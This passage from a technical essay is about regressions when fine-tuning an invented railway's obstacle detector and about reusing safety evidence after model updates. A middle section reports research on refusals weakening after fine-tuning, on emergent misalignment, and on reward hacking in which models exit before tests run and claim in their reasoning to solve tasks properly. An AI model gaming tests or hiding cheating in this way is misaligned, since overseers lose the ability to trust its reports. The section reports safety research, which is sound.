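Suppose a new version of the invented railway's detector raises accuracy on 10,000 test scenes from 95% to 97%. The old version made 500 errors. The new one fixes 300 of them and adds 100, which leaves 300. The negative flip rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new error rate. Here, that is 1% divided by 3%, so a third of the remaining errors are new.

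Suppose that 1,000 of the scenes contain a person on the track and that the old version missed 20 of them. If the 300 corrected errors were all false alarms and the 100 new ones are all missed people, the detector now misses 120. Its miss rate has risen from 2% to 12%, although its overall accuracy has improved. The operator would get fewer needless stops but six times as many missed people, and should reject the update.

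Running both versions and braking when either reports a person would bring back the 300 false alarms as well as reducing the misses to 20, so the operator would have gained nothing from the new version. A better response is to examine the 100 scenes, find what they have in common and train again. If they all show the same worker in an unusual jacket, the problem may be much narrower than the number of scenes suggests. The developer should set a separate limit on new misses of people before testing, so that gains elsewhere cannot offset them.

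Negative flips can occur even when accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2%. Fine-tuning should cause fewer flips because it starts from the old weights. But going back to an earlier pretrained model and fine-tuning it on the old and new data together still causes many, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), which proposes mixing the old and new weights to reduce them.

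Yan and colleagues instead added a penalty for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate almost unchanged at about 30%. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models cut the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but the combined model had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

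*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips can affect examples with high confidence, so engineers cannot limit their review to borderline cases. Some damage also doesn't change the number of flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly but gets it wrong after a small deliberate change that caused no error in the old version.

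### Confidence scores, monitors and downstream software

Fine-tuning can also make a detector's confidence scores less reliable while its answers stay the same. For a correct label with predicted probability p, the usual training loss is −ln p. This loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99, so training keeps pushing confidence up after the answer is right. On a small set of similar scenes, this can easily make the detector more confident than its accuracy justifies.

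Suppose 1,000 detections had a score of 0.9 before fine-tuning and 900 of them were correct. If the same detections now score 0.99 and 900 are still correct, software that treats the scores as probabilities will calculate 10 false detections when there are 100. Engineers often correct this by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant that they fit on separate labelled scenes. One constant can correct scores that are generally too high, but not scores that are too high in fog and too low in sunshine. The scenes used to fit the constant also can't be used as test data.

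Fine-tuning can make a runtime monitor fail if the monitor was fitted to the old model. Some monitors detect unfamiliar scenes by comparing activations, the numbers inside the network, with their usual range. Suppose one activation averages 10 on ordinary scenes, with a standard deviation of 2, and the monitor raises an alarm below 4 or above 16. If fine-tuning raises this activation by 4 on every scene, about 16% of ordinary scenes will trigger the alarm. An unfamiliar object that used to trigger it by producing a 2 will now produce a 6, which does not trigger the alarm.

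The developer can refit the monitor to the new model, but then has to retest the monitor too. A monitor that measures speed or uses a separate lidar avoids the problem because it does not depend on the network's activations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of actions, says that when a system's parts share representations and data, one fault can affect them all. It adds that a model used to evaluate another is good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent.

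Other software may rely on the old model's pattern of errors. Suppose the braking software ignores an object after the detector misses it in three frames in a row. The old detector missed the object in 10% of frames, independently of one another, so it missed all three frames in 0.1% of three-frame windows. The fine-tuned detector misses only 5% of frames, but in runs of ten. It therefore misses all three frames in 4% of windows, 40 times as often as before, even though it is more accurate frame by frame.

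The figures for the detector, the monitor and the braking software are invented, but the robot arms are a real example of a mismatch between a model and its software. The software converts the model's outputs into movements using a scale derived from training data. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they kept the first task's scale throughout. When the scale varied between tasks, skills did not carry over reliably, even if the model had learned each one.

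### Refusals that weaken

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour too. Early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023). Qi and colleagues imitated customers who meant no harm by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers.

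Fine-tuning on the Alpaca collection raised the share of harmful test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on a second collection, Dolly, raised the rates to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made these increases larger.

Mixing in examples of refusals, a form of replay, helped only partly. GPT-3.5's rate was 21.8% with 250 such examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) recommends warning customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Both models are now old and newer ones may lose less, but a developer can only find out by repeating the safety tests after each change.

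### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The models seem to learn from the apparent intention behind the examples as well as from the code.

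*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty as it answered lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and was linked to broad misalignment. Blocking these directions throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Blocking them in the weight gradient left the rate at 26.6%, and editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency either.

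These percentages are less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that rates can shift substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. However, researchers have reproduced it in several model families, even with adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, so training few parameters does not guarantee a narrow change in behaviour.

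### Cheating during reinforcement learning

Developers are unlikely to knowingly fine-tune a commercial product on insecure code, but in 2025 Anthropic reported that reinforcement learning in the environments it uses to train its own models can lead to similar misalignment. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The training rewarded programs that passed their tests, but the team left loopholes open, such as exiting with a success code before the tests ran. In one setting, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most runs.

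The misalignment that followed was uneven. In that setting, the four most misaligned runs had average rates of only 4.0% to 6.4% across the tests, but one run reached 27% on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In another setting, where the models learned about the loopholes from invented documents, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 65% on the same test. The institute's results support Anthropic's finding but don't show that cheating reliably makes a model misaligned.

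The experiments also exposed a problem with the KL penalty, which developers use to keep a new policy close to the old one. Models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat. They were less misaligned in other tests, but they more often wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the task properly, so a developer who relied on that reasoning to detect cheating could miss it.

### Agents that learn from experience

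An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same, because it can save notes on completed tasks and read them before similar ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven language models collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows how often four of these agents carried out the harmful request.

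| Model | Web tasks, before | Web tasks, after | Simulated household tasks, before | Simulated household tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 77.0% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

All seven became less safe on both kinds of task. The notes described how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the result, the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o's rate on web tasks was 51% with notes and 38% with the extra instructions. But part of the rise reflects competence. In about a quarter of the household cases where notes made GPT-4o unsafe, they had mainly helped it format its output as required. Notes about refusals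 reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless tasks.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a similar decline in safety in models trained on data they had generated themselves. The decline occurred in every model tested and grew as training continued.

One response is to freeze the model that does the work and update only the safeguards. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updated a set of written safety rules after each task and retrained a separate guard model less often. Over 1,024 test tasks, 14.0% still ended unsafely, compared with 28.4% when the same safeguards stayed fixed. The agent also completed 76% of its tasks instead of 44%. But the benchmark supplied feedback on safety after every task, which a real operator often could not do.

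### Robots that use language models

Some robots and experimental driving systems are built on language models, so both kinds of loss could occur in one machine. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning on robot data often weakens a model's reasoning and its ability to follow instructions. They reduce the damage by describing movements in words, which makes the robot data more like the model's original training data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead merges parameters after fine-tuning to restore lost abilities.

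*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), however, reports that large pretrained robot models retain their skills well. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such results are too optimistic, because simulated tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. Some tests also calculate the movement scale from all tasks in advance, which gives the model information about tasks it has not yet been trained on. The results on real robot arms support this objection, but they come from one model on one platform.

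Researchers have measured forgetting on physical robots and railway recordings, but the experiments on refusals and emergent misalignment used text, code and simulated tasks, so they do not show that a physical robot would begin to obey dangerous instructions after fine-tuning on its site. An obstacle detector that only labels images has no refusals to lose, but a delivery robot that takes spoken orders might, so its developer should test it with dangerous orders before and after fine-tuning, with the motors disabled.

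## How much operating evidence survives a model update

How much of a detector's test record still counts after an update depends partly on how strong the evidence was before the update. For very rare failures, that evidence is weaker than it appears from the distances tested.

### The limit after a clean run

Suppose dangerous misses happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per km. The probability of driving n km without one is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / n, and ln 20 is very close to 3, so

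upper limit on λ ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were above this limit, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

The invented railway's target is at most one dangerous miss per million km. To show that it meets this target, the detector would have to drive 3.0 million km without a dangerous miss, which would take the fleet about 750 days at 4,000 km a day. A detector frozen for all 180 days of trial running can cover at best 720,000 km without a miss, which gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 4.2 per million km. With monthly updates, the last version has at best 120,000 km, which raises the limit to 25 per million km.

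The same formula applies to published distances. Completing the 30,000 km that Sydney required without a failure would rule out failures more frequent than about one every 10,000 km. The mayor says the Moscow train needed no intervention in its first 4,000 km. Even if the software never changed over that distance, this record is compatible with a true rate of one intervention every 1,300 km.

A good detector can easily fail such a test. A detector that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing 3.0 million km without a miss, and one that is ten times better still has a 26% chance of at least one miss. After a single miss, the fleet would need to cover about 4.7 million km in total to support the same claim, which would take nearly 1,200 days.

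### Kilometres and encounters

A detector can miss a person or hazardous object only when one is on the track. Suppose the invented trains encounter one every 2,000 km, which gives 360 encounters in the 720,000 km. If the detector handles them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/360, or 0.83% per encounter, which is equivalent to the same 4.2 misses per million km.

Once the line opens, some passengers on the platforms will drop things or fall. If encounters become four times as frequent, a miss rate of 0.83% means about 17 dangerous misses per million km, even with an unchanged model. The kilometres run before opening therefore overstate the evidence about safety in passenger service.

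Counting encounters could also make testing quicker. At one encounter every 2,000 km, the target allows one miss in 500 encounters, and showing that the system meets it takes 1,500 encounters without a miss. Engineers who staged 50 a night on a closed line could finish in a month. But the formula assumes that encounters are independent, and 50 approaches to one dummy in the same rain are far from independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious limits from failure-free tests without assuming independence.

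### 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock estimated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the American death rate with human drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to drive that far. The same analysis requires about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers.

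Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release. Their calculation leaves out everything else that engineers know about the car, such as simulation results and the design of its brakes. It also assumes that the car does not change. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), describes this assumption as invariance in both the system and the way people use it. A developer who updates a car every few weeks does not satisfy that assumption over 12 years.

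### Pooling the versions or starting again

The simplest approach is to ignore the updates and add up the distance driven by every version. The invented railway's six versions drove 120,000 km each, so if none of them missed anyone, an engineer could claim 720,000 km without a miss and an upper limit of 4.2 misses per million km.

That limit applies to the average rate of the six versions, not to the rate of the last one. If the versions have rates λ₁ to λ₆, the probability of a clean record is e^(−120,000(λ₁ + … + λ₆)), which depends only on the sum of the rates, so the record limits their average to 4.2 per million km. Five versions with a rate of zero followed by one with a rate of 25 per million km would have about the same chance of a clean record as six versions with a rate of 4.2 each. Pooling is sound if the last version is no worse than the average of all six, which the pooled record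 cannot show.

The opposite policy discards the old record at every update, so only the last version's own 120,000 km count. This is safe, but it wastes evidence when the change is small, and it discourages repairs. Suppose engineers find a fault on day 170. If they correct it, the new version will have only ten days and 40,000 km of evidence by the end of trial running, which gives a limit of 75 per million km. If they don't, the record will look much better even though the detector is worse.

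### What engineers believed before the test

To compromise between these policies, the assessor has to state how much they trust the update. They can do this with Bayesian statistics, by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate before the test (the prior) and then revising those probabilities using the test results.

Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some demanding engineering goal ε. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the final claim that any of them would give.

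Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most p, which is less demanding than ε. The worst prior places all the favourable probability exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. This is the hardest case for a test to resolve, because a terrible system would soon fail, whereas one that only just misses the requirement can run cleanly for a long time. After n km without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

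C = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND benchmark, with the goal that the car be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

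The table applies the formula to the invented railway, with its target of one miss per million km and a goal ten times better.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Confidence in the target after 120,000 clean km | After 720,000 clean km | Clean distance needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0% | 17.5% | 5.7 million km (1,428 days) |
| 50% | 52.7% | 65.7% | 3.3 million km (818 days) |
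| 90% | 90.9% | 94.5% | 0.83 million km (208 days) |

In the bottom row, the last version's 120,000 km raise the confidence by less than one percentage point. Almost all of that confidence comes from the assessor's prior belief, so a safety argument of this form is only as good as the grounds for that belief.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such grounds could come from simulation and from simple safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. An independent lidar that stops the train might justify 90%. A camera-based detector alone probably could not, because its hold-out tests contain far too few encounters to show a miss rate that low.

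After a failure, the method also requires more miles than it would take with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. With 90% prior confidence and one death on record, supporting a claim of at most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under the equal-likelihood prior. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for confidence in a limit is not conservative for every measure, since it gives optimistic results when used to calculate the expected failure rate.

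### Confidence that the new version is no worse

For an update, the same paper adds one more number, the assessor's confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. If the old version drove n_A km and the new one n_B km, all without failures, the worst prior has three possibilities:

- Both versions just meet the goal. This starts with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions just miss the requirement. This starts with probability 1 − θ.
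- The old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the requirement. This starts with probability 1 − φ.

Failure-free kilometres driven by either version are evidence against both being inadequate. But only the new version's kilometres can rule out the possibility that the old version was near-perfect and the new one is inadequate, because a near-perfect old version would produce a failure-free record.

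In the road example, the old version has 69 million clean miles. If φ is 100%, the whole record carries over, so the new version needs no further miles. At 99% it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million.

To apply this to the railway, suppose the developer updates the detector only once, on day 150. The old version has 600,000 clean km and the new one 120,000. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the goal.

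| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Confidence that the new version meets the target | Clean distance the new version needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.5% | 0.23 million km (58 days) |
| 99% | 93.5% | 0.43 million km (107 days) |
| 90% | 84.4% | 1.5 million km (378 days) |
| 80% | 74.2% | 2.2 million km (554 days) |
| 50% | 43.1% | 3.7 million km (925 days) |

At 90%, the new version needs more distance than the 0.83 million km that a detector with no predecessor would need. Zhao and colleagues found the same apparent paradox in their road example. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the detector with no predecessor starts with direct 90% confidence that it meets its engineering goal, while the updated one starts only with the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than a good predecessor. An assessor who can justify direct confidence in the new version should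 include it.

A longer clean record can even reduce confidence. If the old version had driven 20 million km instead of 600,000, the figure in the 90% row would fall from 84% to 55%. The longer record makes it likely that the old version was almost perfect, so the calculation gives more weight to the possibility that the update made it worse. Few engineers would reason this way, which suggests that the two stated beliefs don't provide enough information about a system with such a long record.

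Frequent updates add to the doubt. Having 99% confidence that each of five updates did not make the detector worse gives at least 95% confidence that none of them did. With 90% confidence in each, the minimum falls to 50%.

### Where confidence in an update could come from

Industry already relies on a replacement being no worse than the old system, usually without quantifying this. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, mention French railway safety law, which requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. They studied a case like the replacement of a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, where the key measure is the probability of failure each time the system is needed.

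Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and an assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected failure probability is about 10%, because the assessor's remaining 10% of probability could all fall on a system that fails every time. Testing quickly rules out such extreme cases. In a similar example, where the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, 1,000 failure-free tests reduce the new system's worst-case expected failure probability to 0.104%. After 10,000 tests it is 0.1%, and further tests cannot lower it, because the assessor has given no reason to assume that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

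Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using what is known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Testing soon exposes a very bad system, but if the replacement has improved a very bad system into a mediocre one, it may pass the same tests. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure probability after 100,000 tests without a failure is 26 in a million, whereas reusing the old system's prior would give about 9 in a million.

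They suggest 50% as a cautious figure for ordinary bug fixing, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. Extra runtime checks around an unchanged system could justify a much higher figure. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between the two. The natural way to get evidence is to compare both versions on held-out encounters. If the new version causes no regressions in 500 encounters with people, the 3/n formula still allows new misses in up to 0.6% of encounters, or 3 per million km, which is three times the target. There is therefore too little evidence to show that the update did no harm, just as there was for the original safety claim.

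### When the conditions change

The same reasoning applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue there in spring and summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of its winter scenarios and 9% of its summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Here, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more winter evidence accumulates. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

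The invented railway has the opposite problem if it tests from April to September and opens in October, because nobody could claim that winter is easier than the test period. Littlewood and colleagues cite a famous case of reuse in a new environment, in which the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform was used on Ariane 5. The platform had worked well on Ariane 4, but its software could not handle Ariane 5's higher horizontal speed, and the rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996.

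In a more detailed approach, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and counts a component's successes and failures in each. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which starts at 50% and moves as data arrive. When it is unclear which situation applies, the method splits the observation among the possible ones. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

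Herd and colleagues tried this method on an object detector, using a public set of 10,000 road images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 65.3%. The recall estimate was 65.0% in clear daylight but 25% in fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector found 5 of 22 people. So few people appeared in fog that the poor result there barely affected the overall recall. Changing the starting assumption from 10% to 90% moved the fog estimate from 22% to 28% but barely changed the daylight estimate, so the method shows where an engineer's assumptions still affect the result.

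If a railway records its detector's misses separately for each weather condition, some of the evidence remains usable when the season changes. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of people in clear weather and 2% in fog. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, the overall miss rate is 0.12%. If winter raises that share to 10%, the engineer can recalculate the overall rate as 0.29% without a new test.

CUBICS never discounts old observations, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge, so someone must decide which counts to keep after a model update. Resetting only the situations in the new training data may not be enough, because fine-tuning can change the output in the others too. Many situations would also have almost no data, since six weather types, four kinds of light and five levels of crowding already make 120 of them.

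### Interventions and near misses

Dangerous misses are so rare that engineers look for more frequent events that might predict them. For cars, they usually choose disengagements, when control passes from the automated system to the safety driver. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted models of software improvement to Waymo's disengagements over 51 months in which the software kept changing. They found the models could help plan further testing. In the 2020 paper, however, the group argues against using such trends to decide whether a car is safe.

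One reason is that the disengagement count depends on the driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and some dangerous moments pass without anyone noticing. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, so the count could fall faster than the danger does. A company that has to publish the count also has an incentive to reduce it, whether or not the car gets safer.

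The other reason is that a model fitted to years of steady improvement predicts that the next version will be better again, without any information about that version. If the latest update was harmful, the prediction stays too optimistic until failures begin to accumulate.

The railway could use late detections, in which the detector reports a person with little room to spare, as a proxy for dangerous misses. Suppose there are 100 late detections per million km and one in 100 would have become a dangerous miss in slightly worse conditions, which gives the target rate of one per million km. Suppose an update then halves the late detections, but one in 20 of those that remain becomes dangerous. The rate of dangerous misses has risen to 2.5 per million km even though late detections fell. The halving would also be hard to confirm quickly. At the old rate, the new version would be expected to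 have 12 late detections in its 120,000 km, and it would have six or fewer by chance about 5% of the time.

Near misses are still very useful for finding faults if the log records the type of each error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four errors, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. Salako and Muhammad find that claims based on such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the data cautiously.

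### Replaying old runs on the new version

If the railway keeps its sensor recordings, it can run the new detector on them to see what it would have reported. This is called log replay, and it happens after the event, whereas shadow mode runs the new detector live. Log replay is the most direct way to recover old evidence, because it produces results for the new version and needs no assumption about how the two versions compare.

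Replay recovers more evidence when the developer has kept more data out of training. At one encounter every 2,000 km, the old version's 600,000 km contain 300 encounters. If the developer trained on 200 of them, the other 100 can test the new version, which is equivalent to 200,000 km of driving. Adding the new version's own 120,000 km would give the equivalent of 320,000 km not used in training and lower the limit from 25 misses per million km to 9.4. This assumes that engineers know about every person in the recordings, including any the old detector missed, and have not already used the same encounters to choose between versions.

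The old version's braking causes little difficulty in this case. Suppose it detected someone 300 metres ahead at 80 km/h and braked immediately. A train needs 247 metres to stop at a braking rate of 1 m/s², so the new version has 53 metres to detect the person. Without braking, the train covers that distance in 2.4 seconds, or about 11 frames at Deutsche Bahn's frame rate. On the recording, the train is already braking and takes 2.5 seconds, or about 12 frames. Replay therefore gives the new detector a very slight advantage of about one frame.

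For a system that steers or chooses its speed, replay has the same weakness as shadow mode, because a recording cannot show what the new version's choices would have led to. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem in judging whether an intervention was necessary. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake, so engineers have to use the data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

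One study that Salako and Muhammad cite did this for automated cars on public roads, and also modelled how other road users might have responded. The result depends on that model. If simulated drivers always make room for a car that merges late, a version that merges late will look safe even if it isn't, however many recorded miles are rerun. Engineers can still test the situations in which the two versions first disagree, either on a track or with a safety driver.

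### Proven in use

Railway engineers have long used a simpler argument from experience, in which a component is "proven in use" if it has worked for long enough, in similar enough conditions, to justify using it again. Zhao and colleagues note that both IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and EN 50129, its railway counterpart, allow this kind of evidence. A relay of unchanged design with 20 years of service on similar lines is a good candidate.

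Operating evidence cannot show that a system meets the most demanding requirements, even if its software never changes. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level, SIL 4, but also says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. For a system in continuous use, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that would take 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or more than 4,000 years for ten trains running 20 hours a day.

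One answer is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that regulators certify an aircraft type long before anyone could predict its whole life in service. They need enough confidence for the first few aircraft and the first months, and each period without failures then supports a longer one with a larger fleet. If the railway opened with two of its ten trains, they would cover 24,000 km in 30 days. A detector at the 4.2 limit would average 0.1 dangerous misses in that time, and one at the 25 limit 0.6. Freezing the model throughout trial running would therefore make the opening noticeably easier to defend, and updating it during those 30 days would interrupt the evidence being built up.

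Fleet size limits what operating evidence can achieve in rail. In *Safety First*, a presentation on certifying AI for transit, Lauthier (2026) says that makers of mass-produced cars can argue from fleet data, whereas trains are built in small batches and customised for each site. He recommends freezing the deployed model, with "no learning on the job".

Fine-tuning for each site reduces the number of trains that supply evidence about any one version. Ten railways the size of the invented one, all using the same frozen detector, would together cover 3.0 million km in 75 days. The resulting limit would apply to their average, though, and one difficult line could be much worse. If the supplier fine-tunes a separate version for each line, each version covers only 4,000 km a day and needs 750 days to reach the same distance. Waymo avoids some of this problem by building one system for all its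 cities. A rail supplier could similarly use a common detector on every line and limit local changes to maps and thresholds, whose effects are easier to check. It would give up some performance on each line, but all the lines could share one operating record.

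## Building the safety case for the learning phase and for the release

Even if the invented railway froze its detector for all 180 days of trial running, a record with no dangerous misses would only support an upper bound of 4.2 per million km, and the target is one. The developer therefore has to combine the operating record with other evidence, such as hold-out tests, brake tests and the design of any backup, and explain in the safety case how they fit together.

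A developer who fine-tunes on site needs two safety cases. The learning case supports the claim that it is safe enough to start running and training the detector on the line. The release case supports the claim that one frozen version is safe enough for the public. The two must stay separate because the same event can count for one and against the other. Suppose attendants in the cab brake four times for people whom the detector missed, and nobody is hurt. Those four stops suggest that the supervision works, but also that the detector is not ready. If the operator reports only "180 days without an injury", the report leaves out the evidence that the detector missed people.

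### The learning case

When learning begins, nobody knows how good the detector is on this line. A cautious developer therefore gives it no credit in the safety case for the learning phase and works out what would happen if it detected no one.

The trains in our invented example encounter a person or hazardous object every 2,000 km, or 360 times during trial running. If the attendant fails to brake in time once in 100 encounters, we would expect 3.6 dangerous misses. That is five per million km, and the railway will accept only one per million km in service, so the attendant's vigilance is not enough on its own. If the operator also fences the line and bans track work while trains run, and this prevents 95% of the encounters, the expected number of misses falls to 0.18, or 0.25 per million km. But the trains then have only 18 encounters in six months, so engineers have to stage most of the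 scenes used to train the detector on people.

A speed limit makes the attendant's task easier. An attendant who takes two seconds to react needs to see 291 metres ahead to stop in time at 80 km/h, but only 84 metres at 40 km/h.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Use in the release case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are rarely on the track while trains run | Fence inspections, access records, ban on track work | Trespassers are no more common than the records suggest | Fence inspections only, if the ban ends at opening |
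| The attendant brakes in time | Surprise reaction tests, measured sight distances | Attendants stay alert after months of quiet running | None, if no attendant rides after opening |
| The train stops within the planned distance | Brake tests on dry and wet rails | Rails are no more slippery than in the tests | All of it, plus tests with the weight of passengers |
| Learning stops if an assumption fails | Drills of the stopping rules | Staff can stop the trains without a manager's consent | Evidence about the staff, but not about the detector |

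Stopping rules work best when they test the assumptions directly, before anyone is in danger. Suppose supervisors give attendants 50 surprise tests a week and suspend learning if more than two responses take longer than two seconds. If attendants respond that slowly 1% of the time, the rule would trigger needlessly in about one week in 70. If they do so 10% of the time, it has an 89% chance of triggering in the first week. Uber had a camera on its operator in Tempe but no rule of this kind.

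### The release case

At opening, the attendant leaves and the public arrives, so the release case has to rest on the detector and whatever backs it up.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen version detects people in time | Sealed hold-out encounters and staged trials, all with this version | The test encounters resemble those in service |
| A separate lidar detects most people whom the camera misses | Tests of both sensors on the same scenes | The two seldom fail together |
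| The train slows or stops when conditions leave the ODD | Tests of the monitors with this version installed | Someone has listed the conditions that matter |
| Every train runs the approved version | Digital fingerprints of the installed software | Nobody installs an update without reopening the case |

The developer can get evidence for the release by replaying held-out recordings from the learning phase on the frozen version. Results from earlier versions are much weaker evidence.

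Failures in one version are more useful evidence about later versions than successes are. If version 2 missed a worker behind a signal cabinet, engineers should test every later version with a worker in that position, but a detection by version 2 gives little reason to believe that version 6 will also detect the worker. The full list of hazards that staff found during trial running also still applies to later versions.

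### York's guidance for autonomous systems

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a general method for building such arguments. The method starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then splits that claim into one about operation within a defined context and another about operation outside it.

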